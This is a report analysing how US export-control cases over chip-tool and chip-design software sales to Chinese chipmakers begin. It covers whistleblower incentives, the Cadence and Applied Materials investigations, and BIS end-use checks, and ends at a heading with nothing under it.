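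An engineer at a design-software vendor may worry about being sued for taking documents. Federal law offers some protection by granting immunity from trade secret liability to a person who discloses a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report a suspected violation.

### The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act

A bill in Congress, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, would give a person whose original information led to a qualifying BIS case 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties collected, according to Whistleblower.law's *The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act Would Close a Critical Whistleblower Gap* (2026). The bill also includes safeguards for confidentiality and against retaliation, according to Rocco's *Senate Passes Bipartisan Stop Stealing our Chips Act*, an article for Americans for Responsible Innovation, which endorsed the bill. ExecutiveGov's *Bipartisan House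 Bill Seeks to Strengthen AI Chip Export Control Enforcement* reports that the House version would require BIS to build a secure public portal for tips.

The sponsors were thinking mainly of smuggled AI chips, and the findings at the start of the Senate text single out the diversion of advanced AI chips to adversaries (reproduced in Congress.wiki, 2026). But the programme covers violations of US export control laws in general, so a tip about chipmaking equipment, such as an ion implanter, should also qualify.

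Senators Mike Rounds, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced the Senate bill in April 2025. On 20 May 2026, the Senate removed it from the Banking Committee by unanimous consent (Congressional Record, 2026) and passed an amended version the same day. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved its own version in April, according to Congress Docket's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* (2025). In June, the Senate bill was awaiting action in the House.

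The Senate passed the bill unanimously, which suggests that few people object strongly to the idea, but the bill may run out of time. If it does not become law before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to start again. Congress often passes smaller bills by attaching them to the annual defence bill. Rocco's *Senate NDAA Takes Major Step to Strengthen AI Chip Export Controls* lists three export-control bills in the Senate's amendment to the defence bill, and this one is not among them.

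Under the proposed formula, a whistleblower in the Applied Materials case would have been due between about $25 million and $76 million. In Exyte's case the range would have been $150,000 to $450,000, which is not much for someone who may never work in the industry again. An informant in Coastal PVA's case would probably have received nothing, because BIS suspended the penalty and so collected nothing. The bill would therefore do most to encourage tips about large sales by large companies.

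### The race after an internal report

Many employees raise a concern with their employer before they think of going to the government. Suppose a shipping clerk at the Ohio gauge maker emails her manager on 1 March that the firm's gauges are reaching a listed chipmaker through Singapore. The company and the clerk then each have a reason to report this to the government before the other does.

If a clerk phones an agency about a suspected export violation and the agency opens an inquiry before the company's own report arrives, the company could lose its credit for disclosure at the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). BIS allows no grace period for checking whether the clerk is right, so the company's best protection is to send its first notice early and investigate afterwards.

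When the Justice Department launched its whistleblower pilot, its Criminal Division told companies they could still qualify for a declination if they reported within 120 days of an internal complaint, even if the whistleblower had reached the department first. For the gauge maker, that deadline would be 29 June. The Criminal Division wrote this rule for its own cases, before the department adopted a single policy in March 2026, so it is less certain how far an exporter facing the National Security Division could rely on it.

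The clerk has a similar deadline. If she goes to the SEC or the Justice Department within 120 days of her internal report, the agency can treat her information as though she had submitted it on 1 March, even if the company disclosed the matter in April. If she waits until August, her information may be worthless because the company has already disclosed the matter. The rules therefore give her a reason to report to her employer first, but not to wait long for an answer before going to the agency.

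Her email also gives the company more reason to report the sales. Counting penalties alone, reporting is cheaper than staying silent only if the chance of being caught is above 50 per cent. If managers think the government has a 20 per cent chance of finding the sales by other means, silence looks cheaper. But suppose there is also a 40 per cent chance that the clerk will go to the government and that officials will act on what she tells them. If the two are independent, the chance that at least one happens is 52 per cent, which makes reporting slightly cheaper.

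These invented numbers illustrate how one internal complaint could produce a "voluntary" disclosure. In its papers, BIS would then credit the company without mentioning the clerk. Some of the disclosures in the published cases may have begun this way. A larger award would also make the clerk more likely to report outside the company, so the proposed BIS programme could increase company disclosures as well as tips.

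Disclosure may not be good for her, though. If it halves the penalty, it also halves the money from which BIS would pay her under the bill. If it leads prosecutors to decline the case, there may be no forfeiture to share.

### Forwarders, distributors and competitors

Other companies often know things about a sale that the manufacturer's compliance staff do not. A freight forwarder, which arranges transport for exporters, sees the delivery address. A distributor may know the real customer. A competitor's service engineers may see the manufacturer's new machine in a Chinese factory, and its sales staff may wonder how the manufacturer won an order for which their own firm could not get a licence.

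These companies cannot claim an award, although an individual employee might. BIS offers them leniency instead. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg explain that, under the policy Axelrod announced in 2023, a company earns credit for reporting someone else's violation if the tip leads to enforcement action. BIS will count the tip in the company's favour in any later case against it, even over unrelated conduct. The credit is therefore worth most to companies that expect a case against them, which may also be well placed to know about others' violations.

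One forwarder seems to have benefited from informing on another company. It had helped send servers and network switches to Iran without authorisation, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Forwarder Penalty for Export Violations Eased for Informing on Another Company*. BIS imposed no fine and suspended a two-year ban on exporting. The forwarder had cooperated in its own case, which led to two seizures of goods, and then helped with a separate investigation of a third party. Because it was already in trouble, this is limited evidence about unprompted tips, but it does suggest that cases against intermediaries can lead BIS to other violators.

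Business partners also have reasons to keep quiet. A distributor that reports a toolmaker may lose its main supplier, and may have broken the law itself by delivering the goods. The companies that questioned Bosch about its Huawei sales noticed the problem before Bosch did, but Bosch itself disclosed the case to BIS. A competitor has less to lose from reporting, though it may fear that investigators will look at its own China sales next.

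### Solventum

Several outsiders could have noticed the violation in the Solventum case. Solventum, a Minnesota health-care company, also makes Liqui-Cel membrane contactors, filtration parts that chipmakers use to remove gas from liquids. In April 2026 it agreed to pay BIS $1.6 million over parts that went to two listed Chinese chipmakers.

The larger charge concerned 87 contactors for Semiconductor Manufacturing South China Corporation, an SMIC company known as SMIC South. According to Global Sanctions' *US reaches settlement agreement with Solventum over unlawful liqui-cel exports* (2026), Solventum knew by November 2022 that the parts were for SMIC South. It held licences for sales to that company, but BIS partly suspended them in November 2023. The parts still went to SMIC South in December 2023 and January 2024. Solventum had not sought a separate licence for the order, even though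 both its internal request form and the purchase order contained "SMSC", an alias that BIS had published in SMIC South's Entity List entry.

The other charge covered nine contactors that reached Ningbo Semiconductor International Corporation in January 2021, a few weeks after BIS put that company on the list. All the conduct took place before 3M spun off Solventum in April 2024.

Hoodline's *Feds Nail Maplewood's Solventum With $1.6 Million Fine Over China Sales* (2026) reports that a Solventum spokesman told the Star Tribune the company had "voluntarily disclosed all relevant information to the appropriate authorities" and helped recover the products. This could mean that Solventum came forward before BIS knew anything, or equally that it willingly handed over its records after BIS had started asking questions, which would be cooperation but not what BIS calls a voluntary self-disclosure.

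The size of the penalty favours the second reading. Hoodline puts the sales at roughly $1 million, so Solventum paid about 1.6 times the value of the goods, well above the highest base penalty for a disclosed violation. This is not conclusive, because BIS can adjust a penalty upwards and the sales figure is approximate.

If Solventum did not come forward first, BIS could have learned of the transfers in several ways. It charged the company with aiding and abetting, which implies that somebody else carried out the transfers and had paperwork for them. A distributor or forwarder could have recognised the alias, as could an employee who knew about the suspended licences. BIS may also have found the order itself, because it had reviewed Solventum's dealings with SMIC South only weeks before the shipments began. There is no good public evidence showing which of these happened.

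### Why the record would be silent anyway

The lack of a credited whistleblower is weak evidence that none existed. Applied Materials, Cadence, Coastal PVA and Solventum are the four cases with no confirmed self-disclosure by the company. If insiders had started two of these, and officials publicly credited insiders one time in twenty, the chance of seeing no credit in either case would be about 90 per cent, compared with 100 per cent if insiders had started none.

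One in twenty may even be too high. The SEC has paid whistleblowers more than $2 billion since 2011, and its award notices normally omit the names of both the whistleblower and the company. BIS has less reason to mention a tip because it has no award to announce. In the Coastal PVA case, which is typical, Kharon (2026) reports that BIS quotes what a senior executive said "after receiving an inquiry from BIS", so the agency had evidently learned something before it contacted the company. A distributor, a rival or a customs record could have prompted the inquiry.

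Insiders are sometimes identified by accident. In 2012, Ashley Yablon, the general counsel of the Chinese telecoms company ZTE's American subsidiary, told the FBI that colleagues had discussed how to hide sales of US technology to Iran. The public learned of this within months because the website The Smoking Gun obtained an FBI affidavit describing the interview. Reuters had already reported on the sales, but Yablon gave investigators evidence of a cover-up that they could hardly have got from shipping data. ZTE agreed in 2017 to pay $892 million. Without the leak, outsiders might have credited the whole case to the press.

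### What deters staff in China

Many of the people who know most about an unlawful sale to SMIC work in China, where helping US investigators is dangerous. The Data Security Law of 2021 forbids people and organisations in China to give data stored there to foreign law enforcement bodies without official approval. A 2023 revision broadened the Counter-Espionage Law to cover documents and data bearing on national security and interests, terms broad enough to worry someone holding a state-backed chipmaker's purchase records. A field engineer who emails a customer list to BIS might face prison if the Chinese authorities worked out who had sent it, even if BIS kept the engineer's name confidential.

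US law does not protect that engineer's job either. Meng-Lin Liu, a compliance officer at Siemens's Chinese health-care business, said the company pushed him out after he objected internally to suspected bribery. In *Liu v. Siemens* (2014), a federal appeals court held that the retaliation rule in the SEC's whistleblower law did not cover his case because the events took place abroad. Awards are less restricted, and in the same year the SEC announced one of more than $30 million for a person living outside the United States. An employee in China could in principle receive such an award and still have no legal remedy for being fired.

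Some potential informants are also implicated. Cadence admitted that employees of its Chinese subsidiary had knowingly transferred technology to listed buyers. Such employees risk prosecution if they speak to American officials, and those who played more than a minor role could not collect a Justice Department award.

Chinese distributors are becoming less useful as sources too. Until recently, exporters could require distributors to name their end users, trade lawyer Fisher-Owens told Kharon. That became harder in 2026, after Beijing told Chinese businesses to ignore certain US sanctions on oil refineries. Fisher-Owens expects some distributors to keep cooperating to please their American and European suppliers. Those that won't tell manufacturers who their customers are probably won't tell BIS either.

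Reports about sales in China may be more likely to come from employees outside China, who take a smaller personal risk. Staff in California or Singapore may be able to see a toolmaker's service logs and spare-parts orders, or an EDA vendor's software licence records. But they usually see only what the office in China has entered, so if that office has recorded a false customer name, they may have nothing to report.

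## How did the Cadence and Applied Materials investigations begin?

No public record shows what started either investigation, and neither company seems to have reported itself. BIS was investigating Cadence by February 2021, and federal prosecutors were investigating Applied Materials by August 2022, so later events cannot have triggered either one. The most likely source of a lead on Applied Materials is the many licence applications it sent to BIS. Weaker evidence suggests that the Cadence investigation came from the government's own work on a Chinese military university and its suppliers.

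### What Cadence's staff knew about the alias

In February 2015, BIS added the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT) to the Entity List. The university answers to China's Central Military Commission, and US officials believed that its TianHe supercomputers supported simulations of nuclear explosions. Cadence's Chinese subsidiary had sold to the university since about 2002, but the account was under an alias, Central South CAD Center (CSCC).

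The subsidiary kept selling after the listing. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Order Relating to Cadence Design Systems* covers 56 sales and loans to CSCC between September 2015 and September 2020, worth about $45.3 million.

Several of the subsidiary's sales staff knew who the customer was. According to the Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* (2025), Cadence's export control officer emailed colleagues on the day of the listing that sales to the university would now need licences. Three months later, the head of sales in China told staff to call the customer CSCC in English and to use the university's name only in Chinese characters, because the subject was "too sensitive". In January 2016, an account executive agreed with a professor at the university to keep doing business under the CSCC name. In October 2019, a sales director had a colleague recall a weekly email that connected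 CSCC with the Chinese army and resend it without the reference.

The technicians who installed Cadence's hardware on the campus also knew it was a military site. One called it a "military based campus", and another explained that this was why the customer had no internet access there.

Staff outside China knew less about CSCC, but enough to raise questions. The vice-president for the Asia-Pacific region told a superior in 2017 that CSCC was the "design arm" of the TianHe supercomputer maker. Finance staff had run credit checks on CSCC since 2011 without ever finding any financial information. In April 2020 a credit manager called the customer "an interesting internet phenomena", because there was nothing about it online in English and a colleague had found nothing in Chinese. Cadence then exported another $15.6 million of tools to CSCC.

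Radical Compliance's *Cadence Pays $140M on China Exports* calls weak oversight of an overseas subsidiary the root problem. Weak oversight explains the concealment in China but not the credit checks, which Cadence's global finance staff carried out.

### What outsiders could have noticed

The address was the weakest part of the disguise. Cadence's customer database listed CSCC at 54 Beiya Road in Changsha, which does not exist, but 54 Deya Road does, and it is on the university's campus. In June 2019 BIS added two other Deya Road addresses to the university's Entity List entry. From then on, anyone who compared Cadence's paperwork with the list had reason to be suspicious. Cadence also delivered hardware to campus addresses that differed from those on CSCC's purchase orders, and a freight company might have noticed the difference.

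About $32 million of the $45 million was for hardware, sold or loaned, and almost all of it had to physically cross a border. The rest was for software and ready-made chip designs. The university's staff downloaded such items from Cadence's website, so those exports would have left no customs record.

Foreign governments may have held evidence too. In 2014 and 2016, Cadence's subsidiary wrote letters inviting CSCC staff to training in France and Israel, and stated in them that the university would pay the staff's expenses. If the staff used these letters to apply for visas, two consulates had documents connecting Cadence's customer with the university, although a visa officer would have had little reason to check a US export list.

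Public procurement notices were probably less useful. In May 2016 the account executive reported that the American "embargo" had made it inconvenient for US companies to bid publicly, and that an earlier purchasing plan had fallen through as a result. This gave the buyer good reason to keep later purchases out of public tenders.

All these clues were available before 2021, but there is no public evidence that any outsider acted on one.

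### The five months in which Cadence could have reported

Cadence's own compliance staff worked out who CSCC was before BIS sent its subpoena. In 2020 BIS tightened its rule on sales to military users, and Cadence reviewed its Chinese customers in response. The reviewers found no public record of CSCC, but Cadence's files contained contacts with university email addresses and signs that its hardware was on the campus. Cadence stopped selling to CSCC on about 10 September 2020.

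By then Cadence knew enough to send BIS a first notice. Instead it agreed to move CSCC's contracts to Phytium, a Chinese chip designer that supplied processors for the TianHe machines and shared staff with CSCC. Cadence checked that Phytium was a separate legal company and obtained written assurances from it. But one employee described Phytium and CSCC as "the same customer", and a deputy general counsel wrote that "we also know they are related". Between November 2020 and February 2021, Cadence transferred software and chip designs to Phytium that it had originally exported to CSCC unlawfully. BIS charged these transfers as a further violation.

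The Phytium deal suggests that Cadence had a commercial reason not to disclose the CSCC sales. If it had disclosed them in the autumn of 2020, it would have needed BIS's permission to transfer the same items to anyone else. CSCC had ordered almost $20 million worth of tools that year, according to a sales director, and a vice-president wrote that the first priority was to keep the customer happy. No published email records a decision not to disclose, so this motive is an inference.

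The Department of Justice's *Cadence Design Systems Agrees To Plead Guilty And Pay Over $140 Million* lists Cadence's failure to disclose the misconduct to the National Security Division among the reasons for the plea terms. Cadence very probably did not report itself to BIS either, because, according to a passage quoted in Fenwick's *DOJ and BIS Flex Enforcement Priorities*, it began its internal investigation only after BIS's subpoena arrived.

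### Dating the Cadence subpoena

According to Cadence's SEC filings, BIS subpoenaed the company in February 2021 and the Justice Department did so in November 2023. At least one commentary dates the BIS subpoena to 2020, but the company's date is more reliable because Cadence received the subpoena and could be liable for misleading investors about it.

February 2021 also fits the criminal case better. If BIS had served the subpoena before the end of 2020, Cadence would have been transferring technology to Phytium while under investigation. Prosecutors criticised those transfers and would almost certainly have mentioned this. The mistaken date may come from confusion with September 2020, when Cadence dropped CSCC.

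The subpoena may also explain Cadence's next steps. Around 1 February 2021, Cadence made its last transfer to Phytium and dismissed a sales director in China. On 31 March it stopped all business with Phytium, which prosecutors attribute to an internal compliance review. If the review was part of the internal investigation that followed the subpoena, BIS had prompted it.

BIS listed Phytium on 8 April 2021, the same week The Washington Post reported on the company's military work, so the newspaper's report did not start the case.

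BIS may not have known that CSCC was the university when it subpoenaed Cadence in February 2021. It did not write to Cadence about CSCC until 2 November 2021, and it did not add CSCC to the Entity List as an alias of the university until June 2022, sixteen months after the subpoena. If BIS had known from the start, it would have had a strong reason to warn other American suppliers sooner. It may have held back to protect the investigation, but it is at least as likely that BIS began by asking about something else, perhaps Phytium, and found CSCC in the documents Cadence handed over.

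### How a subpoena turns a suspicion into a case

BIS can issue an administrative subpoena without a judge's approval. If the company refuses to comply, BIS has to ask a federal court to enforce the subpoena, but the legal standard is easy to meet. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the Supreme Court accepted that an agency can investigate "merely on suspicion that the law is being violated". A subpoena is therefore good evidence that BIS had a question about the company, but we can infer little from it about how much BIS already knew.

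Even if BIS had known only that one crate of Cadence hardware was going to a nonexistent street in Changsha, a subpoena for the customer's account would have uncovered 56 transactions and evidence of what the company knew. The address alone could have been a typing error, but the subpoena would have forced Cadence to produce its contracts, delivery instructions and emails. Some of the contracts named the university, the delivery instructions directed shipments to its campus, and the emails from 2015 showed staff avoiding its name.

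The Cadence investigation seems to have grown after the subpoena. According to the plea agreement, as quoted by Fenwick, Cadence identified the employees with relevant files, produced records, helped arrange interviews and answered questions from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) "outside the scope of the subpoena". BIS eventually charged Cadence over a separate problem. Huawei, SMIC and the Russian chipmaker Mikron had been able to download Cadence software after BIS listed them, although Cadence withheld the keys needed to run most of it. SMIC's downloads continued until December 2021, ten months after the subpoena. BIS does not explain how it learned of the downloads, but the obvious source is Cadence's download logs.

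A subpoena can also help BIS pursue violations that would otherwise be too old. BIS normally has five years to bring a case, so the deadline for a hardware sale that Cadence made in December 2016 would have passed by December 2021, more than three years before the settlement. Cadence agreed to pause that deadline. A subpoena does not automatically pause it, but a company under investigation has a reason to agree to a pause, because prosecutors count it as cooperation.

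Subpoenas are less effective at obtaining evidence from China. The records Cadence produced came from outside the country. Prosecutors gave Cadence only partial credit for cooperation, partly because it had not taken the initiative to arrange interviews with some of its staff in China. That credit reduced the maximum fine by 20 per cent, or about $18 million.

In July 2025 Cadence agreed to plead guilty to conspiracy. Its criminal and civil penalties totaled $213 million, but the net amount was about $141 million because each agency credited part of what Cadence paid to the other.

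### Applied Materials' route through South Korea

The first subpoena that Applied Materials disclosed came from a prosecutor, the US attorney in Massachusetts, where the company builds ion implanters. Its SEC filings date the subpoena to August 2022. Later subpoenas included one from the SEC in February 2024 and one from BIS in May 2024.

The unlawful shipments had already ended by August 2022. They followed a "dual-build" plan, as Applied Materials called it, which the company had begun discussing in spring 2020 in case BIS restricted sales to SMIC. Applied Materials made its last direct shipment without a licence from Massachusetts to SMIC on 21 September 2020, four days before BIS's letter required licences for these machines. The day after the letter, a managing director told staff that "we need to go into hyper drive" on South Korea.

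According to BIS, the process began when SMIC ordered a machine. Workers at the plant in Gloucester, Massachusetts, built part of it and packed nearly all the remaining parts. Applied Materials sent everything to its South Korean subsidiary, which until then had mainly refurbished used implanters. Staff there finished assembling the machine, tested it and shipped it to SMIC in China, where installers added an outer enclosure and a loading unit from Singapore. Some machines included a module that was stored in South Korea and then shipped unchanged.

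Applied Materials sent SMIC 54 machines worth about $118.5 million this way between 23 March 2021 and 3 June 2022. Eleven of them left in October 2021. BIS also charged the company with two attempted shipments, on 8 November 2020 and 18 July 2022, each worth about $3.9 million.

Applied Materials risked losing a lot of business with SMIC if it waited for export licences. It estimated its implanter sales to SMIC at $112–150 million a year and its total business with SMIC at more than $1 billion. In January 2021 a managing director warned that competitors were "knocking on their door" and offering SMIC immediate delivery.

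### Why the company saw nothing to disclose

Applied Materials' compliance department believed that the South Korean machines did not need licences. It borrowed a test from customs law, under which a product's country of origin depends on where it was "substantially transformed", and concluded that assembly and testing in South Korea had turned an American machine into a South Korean one. If that had been right, only the rules for foreign-made goods would have applied.

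But the EAR do not use that test, and BIS found that the work done in South Korea had not created a new, foreign-made product, so those rules did not apply.

The mistake also made the checks that might have caught it ineffective. Applied Materials' software automatically blocked shipments to SMIC, but staff overrode the block for each shipment that passed a "substantial transformation" checklist. An internal auditor using the same checklist would have found the paperwork in order every time. At GlobalFoundries, by contrast, the error was an entry in the shipping system that anyone who saw it could recognise as wrong.

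A company in this position knows of no violation to report, so neither the discount for disclosure nor the higher penalty for silence can influence it. Applied Materials had applied for more than 1,100 BIS licences, but that experience with export rules did not help much.

Applied Materials may not have sincerely believed this theory, which permitted exactly the sales it wanted to make. The company used the process only for SMIC and kept supplying every other customer from Gloucester. Its compliance staff had also recognised that restricted American parts could not lawfully be sent to SMIC from any other country.

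However, BIS read Applied Materials' internal documents and still called the error a misunderstanding. The charges also suggest that BIS saw it that way. BIS charged Cadence over the CSCC sales under a provision for acting with knowledge of a violation, but charged Applied Materials over its 54 shipments under the general provision on prohibited conduct. The emails BIS quotes are mostly about speed and revenue, and none shows an employee doubting the legal theory, though BIS chose which emails to quote.

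Applied Materials could have tested its theory by asking BIS for an advisory opinion, which does not require a company to admit anything. No such request appears in BIS's papers. An answer would have taken time, and a negative one would have ended the sales.

A company that misreads the law can still report itself later, as Exyte and Bosch did. But somebody has to challenge the mistake first, and at Applied Materials nobody seems to have done so before the government did.

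The papers attached to the Applied Materials order do not indicate that the company disclosed the violations voluntarily. The settlement agreement mentions voluntary disclosure only for violations that future audits may find. BIS also promises not to bring another case over transactions "investigated by BIS", whereas Exyte's settlement refers to transactions the company had disclosed.

### Licence applications as a source of leads

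In a licence application, a company tells BIS what it wants to send, how much, who will receive it and how the buyer will use it. BIS normally consults other departments, including Defense, so several agencies may see the details.

A licence application can expose an earlier violation even if the applicant does not realise it. For example, if a toolmaker has delivered ten machines to a listed Chinese factory under licence and then applies to send spare parts for fourteen, an official who compares the two figures will want to know where the other four came from. One supplier's application can also expose another supplier if it describes a production line that already contains a rival's new machine.

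Between 2020 and 2022, Applied Materials applied to BIS for more than 100 licences to supply SMIC and its subsidiaries. From October 2020, some of these applications were to ship ion implanters directly from Gloucester, and they were still pending when the company began shipping implanters from South Korea. BIS therefore knew what SMIC wanted to buy. If officials then learned that new Applied Materials implanters were running in SMIC's factories, they could check their files and see that they had not licensed them. A request to send spare parts for one of those machines would have been an even clearer lead, though no public document mentions such a request.

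The timing counts somewhat against this theory. Shipments continued for more than fourteen months while BIS held the applications, so if BIS discovered the violations from the files, it did not do so quickly. BIS's licensing officers and enforcement agents also work in separate parts of the agency, and someone would have had to compare the two files to notice an inconsistency between them.

The Cadence investigation is less likely to have begun with licence files, because Cadence never applied for a licence to supply the university. Another company's application might have mentioned CSCC or Phytium, but there is no evidence of such an application.

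### How well the record supports each trigger

| Possible trigger | Cadence | Applied Materials |
|---|---|---|
| The company's own report | Very unlikely | Very unlikely |
| Licence files | Weak | Strongest candidate, but unproved |
| Export filings | Possible, because of the false address | Plausible, because of the new route |
| A tip | Possible | Possible |
| Intelligence, or work on a new Entity List entry | Strongest candidate, but unproved | Possible |

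The Cadence investigation may have grown out of BIS's work on listing Phytium. The evidence is mainly the timing, since BIS subpoenaed Cadence about two months before it listed Phytium. Officials have to assemble specific evidence about a company's activities to list it, and for Phytium an obvious question was whose design tools it used. A subpoena to Cadence would have been a natural next step. This would also explain why BIS took so much longer to list the CSCC alias.

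The FBI's involvement does little to show how the Cadence investigation began. Prosecutors named BIS and the FBI as the complainants on a form filed with the Department of Justice's *Information*, the document that charged Cadence. BIS also credits its San Jose field office and the FBI with the investigation. The FBI's counterintelligence agents may have supplied the first lead, but they may equally have joined after BIS had found evidence of a crime.

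A tip could have started either case. Many people at Cadence knew about CSCC, and Cadence's compliance staff had identified the problem months before the subpoena. Prosecutors acknowledge that some facts in the plea agreement came from third parties, but do not say who they were or when they came forward. In the Applied Materials case, potential informants included the staff who overrode the shipping blocks, a South Korean contractor that supplied some of the labour, and competitors who wondered how SMIC was getting its implanters.

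Export filings could have raised suspicions about Applied Materials because implanters that had once gone straight to China began arriving half-built at a South Korean plant known for refurbishment. However, a filing for the shipment to South Korea could look harmless, since exporters did not generally need a licence to send this equipment there.

BIS may have been investigating Applied Materials well before August 2022. Its case number ends in "/21", and if that stands for 2021, BIS opened the case while the machines were still leaving South Korea. This is weak evidence, because BIS does not explain its numbering. Shipments also declined before the subpoena. Applied Materials sent six machines in April 2022, none in May and one in June. An attempted shipment in July failed, and BIS does not say why. An official may have contacted the company by then, or SMIC may have needed fewer machines.

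The buyers have added no information about how the Cadence case began. The university and Phytium did not immediately respond to requests for comment, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Cadence to plead guilty and pay US$140mil to US for China sales* (2025). A trial might have revealed more, but in its plea Cadence gave up the right to challenge the government's evidence or demand more of it. The plea agreement does not protect individuals, so prosecutors could still charge former employees. If one of them stood trial in the United States, defence lawyers could press the government on where its evidence came from.

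## What can end-use checks and trade data reveal?

BIS can look for unlicensed sales without waiting for a company or an informant to report them. It can search the declarations that exporters file, and it can send officers to see what foreign buyers have done with American goods. Both methods work best when the goods leave from an American port, the paperwork names the real buyer, and the buyer's country admits inspectors. Many sales to Chinese chipmakers fail to meet at least one of these conditions, and BIS has too few people to follow up on everything it notices.

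### Export declarations

An American exporter usually has to file an electronic declaration in the Automated Export System before a shipment leaves the country. The declaration gives the goods' value, tariff code and destination, and the foreign company receiving them. According to U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *AES Partnership Agency Interfaces* (2006), the details relevant to BIS include the licence type and number.

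Some shipments never appear in the Automated Export System. Exporters generally need not declare EAR99 goods worth $2,500 or less, although since June 2020 there has been no minimum value for goods going to China that are on the control list of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). BIS's *§ 758.2 Automated Export System (AES)* also lets approved companies file declarations up to five days after departure, when officials can no longer stop the goods at the port.

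Software can easily reject a licence number that does not exist, but it is harder to catch an exporter who doesn't realise that a sale needs a licence. Suppose the Ohio gauge maker ships $20,000 worth of gauges straight to a listed chipmaker in Shanghai and enters the code for "no licence required". That code is correct for most sales of gauges, so the only warning is the buyer's name, which somebody has to compare with the Entity List. If the gauges go to a distributor in Singapore, the declaration contains no warning.

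BIS has not always made that comparison. A 2020 audit found that it did not regularly screen unlicensed exports for restricted parties, according to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement* (May 2026). The newer audit, which covers visits related to Russia and Belarus in fiscal 2022 and 2023, found that BIS's specialists were still picking out suspicious shipments by hand, from spreadsheets and searches covering millions of records. Their systems could not flag risky transactions automatically or combine data from different sources. One specialist looked at shipments from the past 12 months, while another went back as far as five years.

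Besides BIS's searches, customs officers use their own software to select suspicious exports. BIS told the auditors that it was already working on automated tools, as funding allowed. Still, a declaration naming a listed buyer could apparently sit in a government database for a long time without anyone at BIS noticing.

If officials notice a problem before a shipment leaves, they can detain it while they work out whether it needs a licence, and the government can seize goods that someone is trying to export unlawfully. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) made 705 detentions in fiscal 2025, about the same as the year before, when the detained goods were worth more than $313 million, according to its *Fiscal Year 2026 President’s Budget Request* (2025). Seizures fell from more than 2,600 to 232 over the same period. Because detentions held steady, such a large drop may reflect a change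 in how BIS counts seizures. Neither the detention figures nor the seizure figures separate chipmaking equipment from other goods.

### What happens in an end-use check

In an end-use check, a US official visits a foreign company that is buying American goods or has already received them. A pre-licence check happens before shipment and helps BIS decide whether the buyer is genuine, while a post-shipment verification happens after delivery. BIS completed 54 pre-licence checks and 1,786 post-shipment verifications in fiscal 2025, in 73 countries. Officials can also check goods that were shipped without a licence, according to the International Trade Administration's *China Country Commercial Guide*.

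Suppose a toolmaker has a licence to send an etching machine to a factory in Wuxi. A BIS specialist selects the shipment for a check, and a supervisor approves the check. The specialist asks the toolmaker for the invoice, the shipping papers and perhaps a photograph of the machine. An export control officer, a BIS official posted abroad, then visits the factory to confirm that the machine is there and that the factory is using it as the licence allows.

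The officer recommends one of three ratings. A favourable rating closes the matter. An unfavourable rating means the officer found signs of a violation, such as the machine having gone to another factory, and BIS's rules then require an investigative lead. If the officer could not complete the check, the rating is "unverified", and BIS should add the company to an internal watch list so that its future licence applications get more scrutiny.

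An authority may first learn of a violation from an unfavourable check. BIS made 676 checks for Russia and Belarus in fiscal 2022 and 2023, and rated 38 unfavourable and 94 unverified. Only the 38 unfavourable checks, about 6 per cent, found signs of a violation, and BIS's staff had failed to open a lead for seven of them. BIS cites the combined share of unfavourable and unverified checks, almost 20 per cent, as evidence that the checks work. BIS checked these shipments because they looked risky, so we cannot infer from this rate how common violations are, let alone among toolmakers' sales to China.

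Checks are also better at finding a missing machine than an unlicensed one. The officer in Wuxi knows which etching machine to look for and will notice if it is gone. To catch an unlicensed machine, the officer would have to spot it among the hundreds of others in a chip factory, recognise it as recent and know that BIS had never approved it. *Export Controls* (2004), a report by Congress's audit office, GAO, already described post-shipment verification as providing only "limited assurance" about how buyers use American goods.

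### Visits in China

China has to approve each end-use check on its territory. Officers must visit within 180 days of shipment, whereas in other countries they can often visit up to five years later, according to *House 90 Day Review Report Calls for Win at All Costs Approach*, a law firm's summary of a House committee report. A Chinese buyer that keeps a machine in the right place for six months can therefore move it with little risk of a later check.

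For more than two years before October 2022, the Chinese government allowed no end-use checks. That month, BIS announced that it could move a company from its Unverified List to the Entity List if officers could not complete a check within 60 days. The Unverified List names foreign companies that BIS has been unable to confirm as legitimate, and BIS had just added several Chinese firms, including the memory-chip maker Yangtze Memory Technologies. By December, Alan Estevez, then head of BIS, had noticed a "change in attitude" at China's commerce ministry, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Seeing ‘Better' End-Use Checks in China* (2022). BIS completed more than 130 checks in China in the policy's first year, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Has Completed Over 130 China End-Use Checks Since UVL Policy Change* (2024).

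The increase also appears in the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement Efforts* (2026), which counts post-shipment verifications for China and Hong Kong together. The last column below shows exports per verification.

| Fiscal year | Exports to China and Hong Kong | Verifications | Exports per verification |
|---|---|---|---|
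| 2020 | 1,565,597 | 84 | 18,600 |
| 2021 | 2,067,020 | 84 | 24,600 |
| 2022 | 2,023,405 | 62 | 32,600 |
| 2023 | 1,907,162 | 238 | 8,000 |
| 2024 | 1,786,369 | 174 | 10,300 |

The mainland was closed to BIS officers in fiscal 2021, so almost all of the 84 verifications for that year must have either taken place in Hong Kong or been approved but never carried out.

BIS objected to a similar comparison in the Russia audit, pointing out that most American exports are outside its jurisdiction and that many others, such as farm goods, carry little risk. The objection is fair, and BIS must check a higher share of risky shipments than the table implies. But even if only one export in a hundred to China and Hong Kong deserved a visit, BIS would have checked about 1 per cent of those in 2024.

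Some of the visits in the table had not taken place when the auditors looked. Of the 642 verifications that BIS approved over the five years, 99 were still open, and officers had not carried out 23 of those, which involved goods worth about $1.75 million. Most of the other 76 visits had taken place, but BIS staff had not rated the results and sent them to a supervisor. Half of the 76 had been open for more than a year, although BIS's guidance allows ten days at most. In five cases, the delay meant that nobody opened an investigative lead.

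BIS's managers learned of the backlog from the auditors. The agency accepted both audit recommendations but disagreed that its enforcement in China had been inadequate, arguing that visits are only one part of enforcement.

The 60-day threat is also weaker against the buyers in the known toolmaker cases. BIS can't threaten to put SMIC on the Entity List because SMIC is already there. BIS could still refuse licences to a listed company that turned away its officers, but that matters less now that it grants such companies very few new licences.

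### More leads than staff

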